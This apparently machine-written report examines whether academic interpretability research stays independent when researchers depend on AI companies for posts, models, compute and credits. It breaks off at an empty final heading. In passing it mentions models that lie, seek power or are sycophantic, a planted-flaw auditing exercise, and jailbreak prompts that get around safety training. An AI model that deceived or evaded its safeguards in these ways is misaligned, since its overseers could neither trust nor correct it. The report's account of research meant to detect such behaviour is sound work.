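# The independence of academic interpretability research with ties to AI companies

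## What interpretability research is and how companies support it at universities

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behavior by studying its internal workings. The engineers who build a large language model choose its design, training text and learning procedure, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. What the model learns is stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which nobody can simply read. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do when the model runs. Some try to identify the actual steps of computation and call their work "mechanistic" interpretability. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve that name for studies that alter a model's internals and observe what changes.

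Universities and companies built the field together. Between 2016 and 2019, language technology researchers compiled a long catalog of what language models store about grammar. Mechanistic interpretability developed largely inside companies. Chris Olah, who did much to start it, worked on it at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Company and university researchers still write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the startup Goodfire, as well as from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University. When university researchers depend on such companies for pay, equipment or their next job, this could affect which questions they study and whether they publish when a method works poorly.

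### Reading one sentence inside a model

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examines whether a language model internally represents a sentence such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false. Marks and Tegmark worked at Northeastern and MIT and used Llama 2, a family of models that Meta had released for download. Such a model turns each word or punctuation mark in its input into a list of several thousand numbers and recomputes the list at each layer. These numbers are called the model's activations.

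To find out where to look, the two researchers first ran the model on the Chicago sentence and on the same sentence with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes it true. Each time they asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the model toward TRUE. Swaps at the city's name had an effect, as one would expect, and so did swaps at the very end, where the model was about to answer. Swaps around the full stop that closed the sentence also had an effect. A full stop has no truth value of its own, so the model probably stores a summary of the whole sentence there.

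Next they recorded the activations over the full stop in many true and false sentences, and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain a given piece of information. The simplest probe in the paper subtracts the mean activations of the false sentences, μ⁻, from those of the true ones, μ⁺. This gives a direction in the space of activations, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and the probe classifies a new sentence with activations x as true if θᵀx is high. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy.

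High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false sentences and measured whether the model then called them TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false sentences TRUE as confidently as true ones, their best direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, produced a direction from the same sentences that scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified about equally well. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later proposed that such a direction exists because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that keeps track of truth predicts the next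 words better.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, lets researchers study a model's activations without first choosing what to look for, as they must with a probe. It is a second model, trained to rewrite activations as a few active "features" that people can label. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimizes ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Given the Chicago sentence, an SAE might show one feature for American cities and another for Canada. Naming features takes judgment, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of such tools are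 not self-explanatory. Researchers also disagree about how much SAEs add to a plain probe.

### Why the work depends on whoever releases the model

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that mechanistic interpretability is impossible with a closed model, which outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text, as in a chat window. It is sometimes possible with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters outsiders can download, but some questions also require the training data or code. Outsiders who test commercial models mostly get closed access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

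Companies have a security reason for limiting outside access to their models' internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that someone who can see a model's activations may be able to reconstruct part of the model. It describes two remedies, a special interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers and visits to the company's premises. Either would let outsiders do much deeper work, but the company would still decide who gets access.

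Universities can rarely build a substitute for companies' AI models. Industry produced 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a count cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers drawn at random from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Of the 50 papers with only academic authors, 43 used an already trained model, almost always one from a company. Eleven of the 50 did interpretability or similar analysis, compared with five of the 44 papers with an industry author. The sample is small and old, but the pattern makes sense because interpretability needs less computing power than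 most AI research. A laboratory with little money can therefore do it, provided that a richer organization supplies the model.

### The ties, and what they are good for

In this report, a company tie is any link between a researcher and a company with a stake in the results. The researcher may hold a post at the company. The survey by Barez and colleagues, for example, lists its first author at both the University of Oxford and a company, Martian. The researcher may also hold equity (shares or options) or receive a fee or research grant. Some ties consist of model access or compute grants, meaning free or discounted computing time or model use. Hoping to get a job at the company also counts as a tie.

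These ties give a company very different amounts of leverage. A downloaded model gives it little because the researcher can keep a copy. Meta could not have taken Llama 2 back from Marks and Tegmark if they had published something unflattering. Computing credits and access to unreleased models give it more, because credits need renewal and the company can end access. Equity ties the researcher's own wealth to the company's reputation, so the company doesn't need to threaten anything. The hope of a job is the hardest tie to observe, because a doctoral student who wants an offer from a laboratory has not yet received anything to declare.

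There is still a good case for these ties. The truth-probe study could not have been done in its present form without Meta's release, yet its authors chose their own question and listed only universities as their employers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that released models let outsiders check what developers say about them. Companies also know things that universities do not. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with specialists in AI safety and ethics, places great value on the companies' research talent and their data on how people use the models, even though one policy manager objected that people trust evidence from laboratories with a business reason to make their models look robust.

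Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which professors with industry funding published more than others. That may only mean that companies choose to fund productive professors.

### Who gains if interpretability works

AI laboratories benefit from interpretability research because they cite it as a safety measure. Anthropic reported experimenting with interpretability methods when it assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Some startups benefit more directly because they sell interpretability as a product. Academics who have built careers on these methods also benefit, even without ties to a company.

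In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give way to users who try to trick it. Amodei bet strongly that the field would reach this goal within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. The results at the time were more modest. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its models, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value, and thought it was too early for governments to require such scans.

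Amodei's essay also serves a business purpose. He writes that Anthropic invests in interpretability startups and will try to turn the research into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers must be able to explain decisions. He calls on academics to join the field, since much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources, and advertises jobs at Anthropic in the same paragraph. In a footnote, he complains of "substantial cultural resistance in academia" and mentions reports that a major conference had rejected an interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext. Some of that resistance may have been justified. A year and a half later, Barez and colleagues wrote that many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Several of these researchers list a company as an employer, so company ties don't rule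 out a sober assessment.

### Conflict of interest and bias

By the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which deals with American medicine, someone has a conflict of interest when their situation could allow a secondary interest, such as money, to have too much influence on their judgment about a primary one, such as sound research. The conflict exists whether or not the person is influenced. Saying that a professor with shares in an interpretability startup has a conflict of interest therefore describes the professor's situation without accusing the professor of anything. Bias is an outcome, meaning a finding or a whole literature that favors the secondary interest, and anyone who alleges it has to demonstrate it.

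Conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern money. The National Academies say this is because money is easier to measure than ambition, not because it corrupts more. They add that companies exert influence mainly through money because they cannot confer professional rewards such as scientific prizes. That second reason applies poorly to AI, because an AI company can let a researcher study the internals of a model that almost nobody else may examine, and a good paper on such a model can establish that researcher's career.

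Ambition is harder to classify. The National Academies count the desire for professional advancement among the secondary interests. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think this makes the concept too vague to act on. Researchers can't give up their training the way they can sell shares. Owning shares also biases researchers in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist can become famous on either side of a dispute. By their account, equity in an SAE company creates a conflict of interest, while ten years of work on SAEs is only an interest.

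The distinction is useful but does not quite fit here, because a professor whose students, software and grants all depend on one method is predictably inclined to favor it. If that professor also has a company tie and reports a favorable result, the tie is only one possible explanation. A fair test of the tie's effect would compare researchers with and without company ties who are equally invested in the method.

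Influence could enter a study without fraud, through the choice of question, the design of the test, the decision to publish or the wording of the conclusion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sponsor can shape the questions of a whole field by funding scientists who already share its views, without interfering in their work. These scientists may all be sincere. For example, a company that sells feature-finding tools could fund the search for new features and never fund a test of whether a simple probe would work as well.

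Researchers' design choices can affect a study's conclusions more than outsiders tend to suppose. Marks and Tegmark trained an extra probe on likely and unlikely text to check that their other probes were detecting truth rather than plausibility, and on some test sets the extra probe did worse than chance. Without this check, their accuracy figures would have been the same but weaker evidence that the probes detected truth. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media. In a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results at p < 0.1. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, done in collaboration with Meta, corrected for multiple comparisons, which raised the p-value of one effect on votes from 0.015 to 0.076, so it did not count as significant. Either standard is defensible, so a reader who sees only one of the papers has no reason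 to object.

The results most at risk of going unpublished are skeptical findings, which show that an interpretability method does not work, works no better than a simpler one, or has been oversold. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval before they publish, and outsiders cannot count the studies that remain unpublished.

Wording is the subtlest of the four. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large models represent the truth of factual statements, but later note that they cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed" and that they studied only one family of models. A company's announcement could repeat the conclusion and omit these limitations. *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, an essay by haleymoller, argues that bias enters interpretability this way, through emphasis and framing, because the people with the deepest access have the strongest reason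 to show that models can be understood. The essay does not identify a finding that a company changed, and haleymoller also had an interest in the subject because of a publication they were launching about it.

Aitken and colleagues measured how heavily academics rely on industry, but say that reliance does not establish capture. Establishing capture would require showing that researchers would have asked other questions, or described their results differently, without the companies. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields in which industry had a strong presence with others in which it did not.

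## Researchers who hold university and company posts

A researcher who holds a university post and a company post at the same time has a dual affiliation, which is the easiest company tie to see. Computer scientists argued about dual affiliation in 2018, and their arguments apply to interpretability researchers.

### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

In July 2018 Facebook hired several professors for its AI research division, FAIR, and let them keep their university posts. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was also a professor at New York University. In its announcement, Facebook (2018) described dual posts as common at FAIR and gave examples from McGill, Georgia Tech and Tel Aviv University. LeCun wrote that these researchers could go on teaching, advising students and publishing, much as many professors of medicine, law and business do alongside outside work. Axios reported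 in *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) that Facebook had given at least a dozen AI researchers such posts by September.

Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, all professors of computer science, replied in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", arguing that dual affiliation harms students and hobbles research and innovation. GeekWire reported that Dan Weld of the University of Washington worried that Facebook was "eating the seed corn", because universities without faculty cannot train the next generation of researchers. People were already suspicious of academics' dealings with Facebook. Earlier that year the public had learned that Aleksandr Kogan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, had passed data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles to the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Matthews (2018) asked in *Is the academy too close to Silicon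 Valley?* whether joint posts might be a more defensible way for universities and technology companies to work together.

The objection about time is the easiest to check. LeCun spent 80 percent of his working time at Facebook, which left one day a week for the university. A professor who spent that whole day advising five doctoral students could give each of them about an hour and a half. Other posts took less time. Carnegie Mellon University announced that two of its roboticists would work part-time for Facebook and keep their teaching and research duties. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed a 50-50 split. The objection is strong against a post like LeCun's and fairly weak against a company post that takes one day a week.

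Students can also gain from an adviser's second job. Facebook later planned up to eight joint projects a year with Berkeley, each with a graduate student, the student's adviser and a Facebook researcher. A student on such a project works with people and equipment that few universities have. But if the company dislikes a result, a student whose adviser also works there has nobody senior on the project who is independent of the company.

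The two sides also disagreed about how free these researchers were. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who spent most of his time at Facebook, told Axios that researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company. Etzioni said an industrial laboratory is "also accountable to the corporation". Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, said that an academic might ask, for example, how social media changes the way people think, whereas a social media company might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer.

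Malik and DeDeo could both be right, because a company that blocks no papers still chooses whom to hire. Malik had also worked at Facebook for less than a year. A scientist whose papers have all been approved cannot easily tell whether colleagues have dropped ideas they expected to cause trouble.

LeCun told reporters that Facebook was not too possessive about intellectual property, according to GeekWire. A contract would give a university more protection than a manager's assurance. UIDP, an organization that helps universities and companies work together, says such a contract should settle matters including the right to publish, data rights, intellectual property and the position of students (UIDP, 2020). In interpretability, the property might be a set of trained sparse autoencoders or the code for reading a closed model's activations. If the company keeps these to itself, other researchers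 cannot repeat the study.

The best argument for shared posts is that some research needs a company's systems. Geoffrey Hinton took leave from the University of Toronto in 2012 to join Google, and in 2015 published a paper there with colleagues on "distillation", a way to get a small model to perform nearly as well as a large one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea almost a decade earlier. Google's computers and its private speech and image data let Hinton's team extend the idea to neural networks and show that it worked at scale. The paper had more than 14,000 citations by 2023. The work also suited Google, which wanted models small enough for phones.

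LeCun also made another good argument, that the alternative might be worse. Brackett reported in Digital Trends that LeCun said Facebook did not hire away large numbers of faculty into full-time jobs "bottled up behind a wall of non-disclosure agreements". Critics told Axios they would prefer companies to pay for endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. That would keep professors on campus, but their work would still depend on company money.

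Later events at Facebook, now called Meta, gave professors another reason to keep a university post. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and the next month LeCun was planning to leave. Smith (2025), writing in *Fortune*, interpreted LeCun's plans as a disagreement about the role of research in an industry increasingly driven by product deadlines. If a company withdraws the freedom it gives its researchers, a professor who has kept a tenured post can go back to it.

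### How company work changes a professor's research

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) tested some of these claims on 3,965 AI researchers who had worked for a university and a company at the same time. Together they had written 77,847 papers. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, and papers without it averaged 38. Most of that gap exists because companies hire strong researchers. To remove this effect, Yue compared papers that the same person had written with a company team and with a university team. The company papers still received 12 to 44 percent more citations, depending on the estimation method.

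With their company teams, these researchers were also more likely to work on subjects such as engineering and language processing, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. Recht and other critics feared this kind of influence, although it came with more citations.

Yue explains both results with a simple model. A researcher has several project ideas, each with a scientific value and a value to the company. At a university, the researcher chooses the idea with the highest scientific value. A company steers the researcher toward ideas that are valuable to it, but it also supplies resources such as data and computing power. The quality of the finished paper depends on both the idea's scientific value and these resources, so it can rise even if the researcher has given up a scientifically better idea.

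Some invented numbers show what this could mean for interpretability. Suppose a professor could either test whether a sparse autoencoder beats a linear probe (S = 8, F = 2) or look for new features in a company's model (S = 6, F = 9), and that a paper's quality is S × R, with R = 1 at the university and R = 1.5 at the company. The professor would run the test at the university, producing a paper that scores 8, but would look for features at the company, producing one that scores 9. The company's paper is better by this measure, but nobody has tested whether the autoencoder beats the probe.

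Citations are also a poor guide to independence, because a paper can attract many of them by introducing a useful tool or because a famous company publicized it. Yue's comparison also cannot fully separate the company's influence from the researcher's own planning, since a professor may save the ideas that need the most computing power for the company team. The change in topics is more relevant to independence, but it concerns broad subjects and does not show whether dual-affiliated researchers publish fewer skeptical findings about a method their company uses.

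### What universities allow

American universities commonly let professors spend about one day a week on outside work. Harvard caps outside work at 20 percent of a professor's total professional effort, and some of its schools are stricter, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Balancing the Professorial and Professional*. Professors also submit financial disclosure forms to their schools, and administrators check them. Harvard Medical School requires its faculty to report every outside job, paid or unpaid, including honorary posts at other universities. A post that took four days a week, as LeCun's did, would far exceed Harvard's limit, so a professor there would presumably need leave or a different kind of appointment.

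Such limits mainly address what universities call a conflict of commitment. AAUP's *Faculty Employment Outside of the University* includes the Association of American Medical Colleges' definition of the term, which covers outside activities that interfere with a professor's obligations to students, colleagues and the university. This differs from a conflict of interest. A professor who advises an interpretability startup for two hours a month and owns 1 percent of it has almost no conflict of commitment but could have a large conflict of interest. Spending every Friday on an unpaid project at a company could create a large conflict of commitment with almost no conflict of interest.

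Universities have separate rules for financial interests. Stanford's *Best Practices for Faculty Start-Ups* covers professors whose companies want to license technology from the university. The professor must tell the deans about any consulting fees or stock options, keep university duties apart from company duties, and leave negotiations with Stanford's licensing office to someone else. Some researchers must also follow federal rules on equity. These procedures can protect the university and its students, but they do little to help readers of the professor's papers, because the disclosures go to administrators.

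Universities increasingly encourage outside posts as well as policing them. In an interim report based on conversations with people in the field, the Computing Community Consortium (2019), an American body that represents computing researchers, noted a significant increase in joint appointments. It added that universities were finding these arrangements harder to understand and manage, and it was concerned about the effects on their culture and teaching. Five years later, UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) said that students, universities and companies all benefit from joint employment. UIDP's enthusiasm is unsurprising because it exists to promote such cooperation.

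### Shared posts, leave and hiring today

Some interpretability researchers hold both university and company posts and list both on their papers, as Barez does on a survey written with colleagues. Others take leave from a university, found a startup or advise one. Doctoral students intern at companies, and some join them after graduating. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has also hired academics.

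Harvard began its Catalyst Professorships in 2024 to encourage professors to maintain relationships with the private sector. Two of the first three holders work in AI. Boaz Barak, a professor of computer science, is also on OpenAI's technical staff, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

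The former adviser in that headline is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI. In that role, Stubbs helped secure access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. In October 2026, less than three weeks after the faculty's dean announced that Stubbs was stepping down as adviser, Anthropic announced that Stubbs had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board and advises the company's leaders on AI risks. Stubbs remains a Harvard professor and sits on the faculty's generative AI committee. The new adviser, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

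These facts do not imply misconduct, although *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) would count any academic's company affiliation as a conflict of interest. A seat on an oversight body differs from a job on a research team because an overseer may have to oppose the company's managers. The ties at Harvard matter more for how the university chooses and uses AI products than for interpretability research.

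A professor on leave can work full-time at a company without giving up the university post. Jelani Nelson, a department chair at Berkeley, went to Anthropic on leave in 2026. Nelson is not an interpretability researcher, but the arrangement would be the same for someone who is. A professor on leave may still have doctoral students at the university, and those students have a reason to think about how their work will look to the company.

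In 2026, Aryaman Arora went from a PhD at Stanford to Anthropic's interpretability team. Arora had co-written AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. Anthropic has invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, so the move is some evidence against the fear that a skeptical finding ends a student's chances at such a company. One case cannot settle the matter, because there would be no record of students who avoided skeptical projects in the hope of a job. Peter Hase, another interpretability researcher, joined a foundation and kept an affiliation with Stanford. A foundation has its own funding preferences, but it usually doesn't sell the models or tools that its researchers assess.

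Companies can influence students who have no tie to them. Raffel (2026) writes in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* that academic researchers, often students, come to him in despair after someone in industry has said something disheartening about the value of academic work. He tells them not to worry too much. But students who judge a project by whether a company would use it let that company influence which questions they study.

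### Counting the authors of one paper

Author lists are the obvious place to look for company ties, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much a reader can learn from them. It has 29 authors, whose affiliations in the version that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in September 2025 are grouped below.

| Type of organization | Authors | Affiliations on the paper |
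|---|---|---|
| University | 9 | MIT (3), Northeastern (2), Harvard, Tel Aviv, Melbourne, and one author at both King's College London and Imperial College London |
| AI laboratory | 5 | Anthropic (3), Google DeepMind (2) |
| Startup | 2 | Goodfire, Leap Laboratories |
| Nonprofit or independent group | 13 | Apollo Research (6), Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, MATS, METR, Pr(AI)²R Group, Timaeus |

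Of the authors listed, 31 percent work at universities, 24 percent at laboratories and startups, and 45 percent at nonprofits and independent research groups. The paper's two contact authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, were both at Apollo Research. Comparing only universities with companies would leave out almost half of the people who wrote this agenda for the field.

No author lists both a university and a company, but some of the nine academics may still have company ties. An author may leave out a part-time post, and shares, consulting fees and computing credits do not normally appear as affiliations. The nonprofits are also hard to classify because a formally independent group can still get money or model access from a laboratory. The count of affiliations also does not show who decided what the paper would include. The five laboratory authors may have shaped much of it or commented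 on a single section.

The affiliations in an author list also go out of date quickly. A note on the paper's first page reads "Work done prior to joining Anthropic", so at least one person changed jobs around the time of publication. A better count would record where each author worked during the research and where they went in the next two years. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language research, did part of this. Its coders had instructions to look up each person's current employer, mark anyone who worked in both academia and industry as "DUAL", and use the affiliation on the paper if the current one was unclear. This method can find a second job that the paper omits, but it may also credit a new employer with work that someone did before joining.

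### When researchers leave universities

Shared posts are a small part of a larger movement of researchers into companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a 2026 working paper, reports that 68 percent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. The study followed about 42,000 researchers, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article reports that researchers under 40 were roughly six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40, and that about 70 percent of those who moved were still in companies five years later. It also reports that annual pay for the best-paid 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

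New graduates have also moved toward industry. The outlet also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that about 41 percent of graduating AI PhDs went to industry in 2011 and about the same share went to academia. By 2022, 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. A doctoral student in interpretability is therefore likely to see a company job as the normal next step, even if the student's adviser has no company tie.

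Michael Gofman, a finance professor, has studied how departures of AI professors affect the creation of AI startups. He told Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* that a departure had no measurable effect on startup formation where the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. This suggests that how much a university loses depends on whether someone takes over the professor's work. But startup formation is a narrow measure of that loss, because a new professor might train just as many founders and have no interest in checking whether the predecessor's interpretability methods worked.

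The loss can also affect who is available to judge the companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the laboratories build. Between May and July 2026, for example, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. The professors will produce research on that subject for people in government and business. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some observers worry company backing can distort such work. An interpretability researcher who joins a laboratory is in a similar position, because they often study the laboratory's own models.

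Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have gone to AI laboratories on leave to stay there. He would like them to return and teach what they have learned. But he said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she moved because safety research on the most advanced models required data, computing power and a budget that the company could provide.

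## Models and computing power supplied by companies

University researchers can get some of these resources from companies without working for them. Companies release models for download, give away tools that would be expensive to build, and grant credits for their paid services. How much a laboratory needs this help depends on the experiment.

### What an experiment consumes

An experiment on a model's internals needs memory for the weights, disk space for the activations and processor time. Researchers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor, or GPU. A model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes, which requires two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that well-equipped laboratories use. Working with larger models is much harder, according to Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight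 and NDIF*. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it has to run on several machines, and the researcher must fit the experiment around the software that divides the model among them.

The space needed to store activations varies widely between experiments. Gemma 2 9B, a model that Google released for download, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 3,584 numbers at each layer, or about 14 kilobytes. A linear probe trained on one token from each of 10,000 sentences needs about 140 megabytes of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs far more data because it has to find thousands of features without labels. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, trained most of its SAEs on 4 or 8 billion tokens. The activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 110 terabytes at a single place in Gemma 2 9B.

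The same paper makes it possible to estimate the processor time. To train an SAE with about 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens. For 8 billion tokens, that comes to

(8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096) × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds,

or about 24 hours on eight chips, which is 195 chip-hours. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs at three places in each, which makes 126 places. It also released about five versions for each place, which differ in how many features are active at once. The paper gives no costs in dollars, so the table assumes $2 per chip-hour and $20 per terabyte of disk.

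| | One SAE | One SAE at each of 126 places | Five SAEs at each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 110 terabytes | 13,900 terabytes | 13,900 terabytes |
| Processor time | 195 chip-hours | 24,600 chip-hours | 123,000 chip-hours |
| Processor cost | $390 | $49,000 | $246,000 |
| Disk cost | $2,200 | $277,000 | $277,000 |

University budgets vary widely, but suppose a laboratory can spend $50,000 a year on computing. One SAE would cost about 5 percent of that, and the full set would cost more than ten years' budget. The laboratory could avoid most of the disk cost by reusing its disks for each layer in turn, but the processor time alone would still cost five years' budget.

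Universities can therefore afford to study SAEs, but most laboratories can't afford to train one for every layer, which researchers need to follow a computation through the whole model. Google's complete release, which also covered a smaller and a larger model, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

### Google's free sparse autoencoders

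Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for free in August 2024. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each version separately, with more than 30 million features. Anca Dragan, who had moved to Google DeepMind from Berkeley for such resources, co-wrote the accompanying paper. Anyone may download the SAEs and use them for any purpose if they credit the source. Google does not select the projects, and researchers do not have to show it their results. The Gemma 2 models themselves come under a separate license that Google wrote.

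Google decides which models the SAEs fit. Nobody can use them to study Gemini, the model that Google sells. The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, has SAEs at only three of its 46 layers. Google also chose the type of SAE and the training text, and a researcher who wants to change either has to pay to train new SAEs.

Lieberum and colleagues invited criticism of SAEs, which they call an immature technique. Their list of open problems includes "red-teaming" SAEs, which means trying to show where they fail. Free SAEs make it cheaper both to look for new features and to check whether the features are useful.

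Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is much larger than the first Gemma Scope. It covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions that Google trained to chat. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, roughly five times as much as for the first release. Google hopes that researchers will use the tools to audit AI agents and to work on problems such as hallucinations, sycophancy and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Google's own products have these problems, but most people who worry about AI safety would probably choose to work on similar ones.

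In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the release would still be useful. Universities received their largest supply of SAEs from a team that was turning to other work, which could keep academics working on a method after its supplier has lost some interest in it. The team also says that ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, would switch its teaching material to the new tools, so its students would practice on Google's models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) already builds on *Gemma Scope 2* to examine what changes inside a model when it learns from example answers.

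### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and offer researchers compute grants instead. When OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025, it offered up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for any of its publicly available models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, its staff choose projects by reviewing proposals every three months and checking whether they fit the program's "objectives and research priorities".

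It lists interpretability among its areas, with the question "How do these models work, mechanistically?" The credits do little to help answer that, since they pay only for a model's output. An interpretability laboratory could still use them for supporting work, such as having a GPT model write labels for thousands of SAE features.

Researchers do not need OpenAI's permission to publish. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, the company welcomes papers about its API, the interface through which other programs use its models, and asks researchers to report any security problems they find. It reserves the right to take "appropriate actions" when a publication concerns security or misuse. But a researcher who needs more credits has to apply again and describe the progress of the work, so OpenAI may learn of an unwelcome result before it decides on the second grant. Grant holders must also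 obey the usual rules for customers. The company advises people who think their research got their account banned to file an appeal, which offers little reassurance to researchers who study how models misbehave.

A $1,000 grant gives OpenAI little leverage, since it would be 2 percent of the $50,000 budget assumed above. Early access to an unreleased model is harder to replace, and OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let the company withdraw it without notice.

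Anthropic has offered free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, also without access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked applicants for two or three sentences about their plans and links to their most relevant alignment research. The form was short, but the request for earlier work probably favored people already in the field.

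Anthropic and OpenAI are more generous to scientists who want to use their models than to those who want to study them. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. OpenAI planned to give researchers in eligible scientific fields a free year of ChatGPT, and received so many applications that it decided to award the first 10,000 places by lottery, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. With a lottery, OpenAI decides who is eligible but does not choose among the eligible applicants.

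Anthropic has also tried giving outsiders access to data that only it holds. In spring 2026 three research institutions designed and ran studies of how people use Claude, while the raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and "research accuracy". Accuracy is the vaguest of these grounds, because a company and a critic can easily disagree about it. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company. Similar terms might work for studies of Claude's activations, but this pilot covered only usage.

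### Public and nonprofit alternatives

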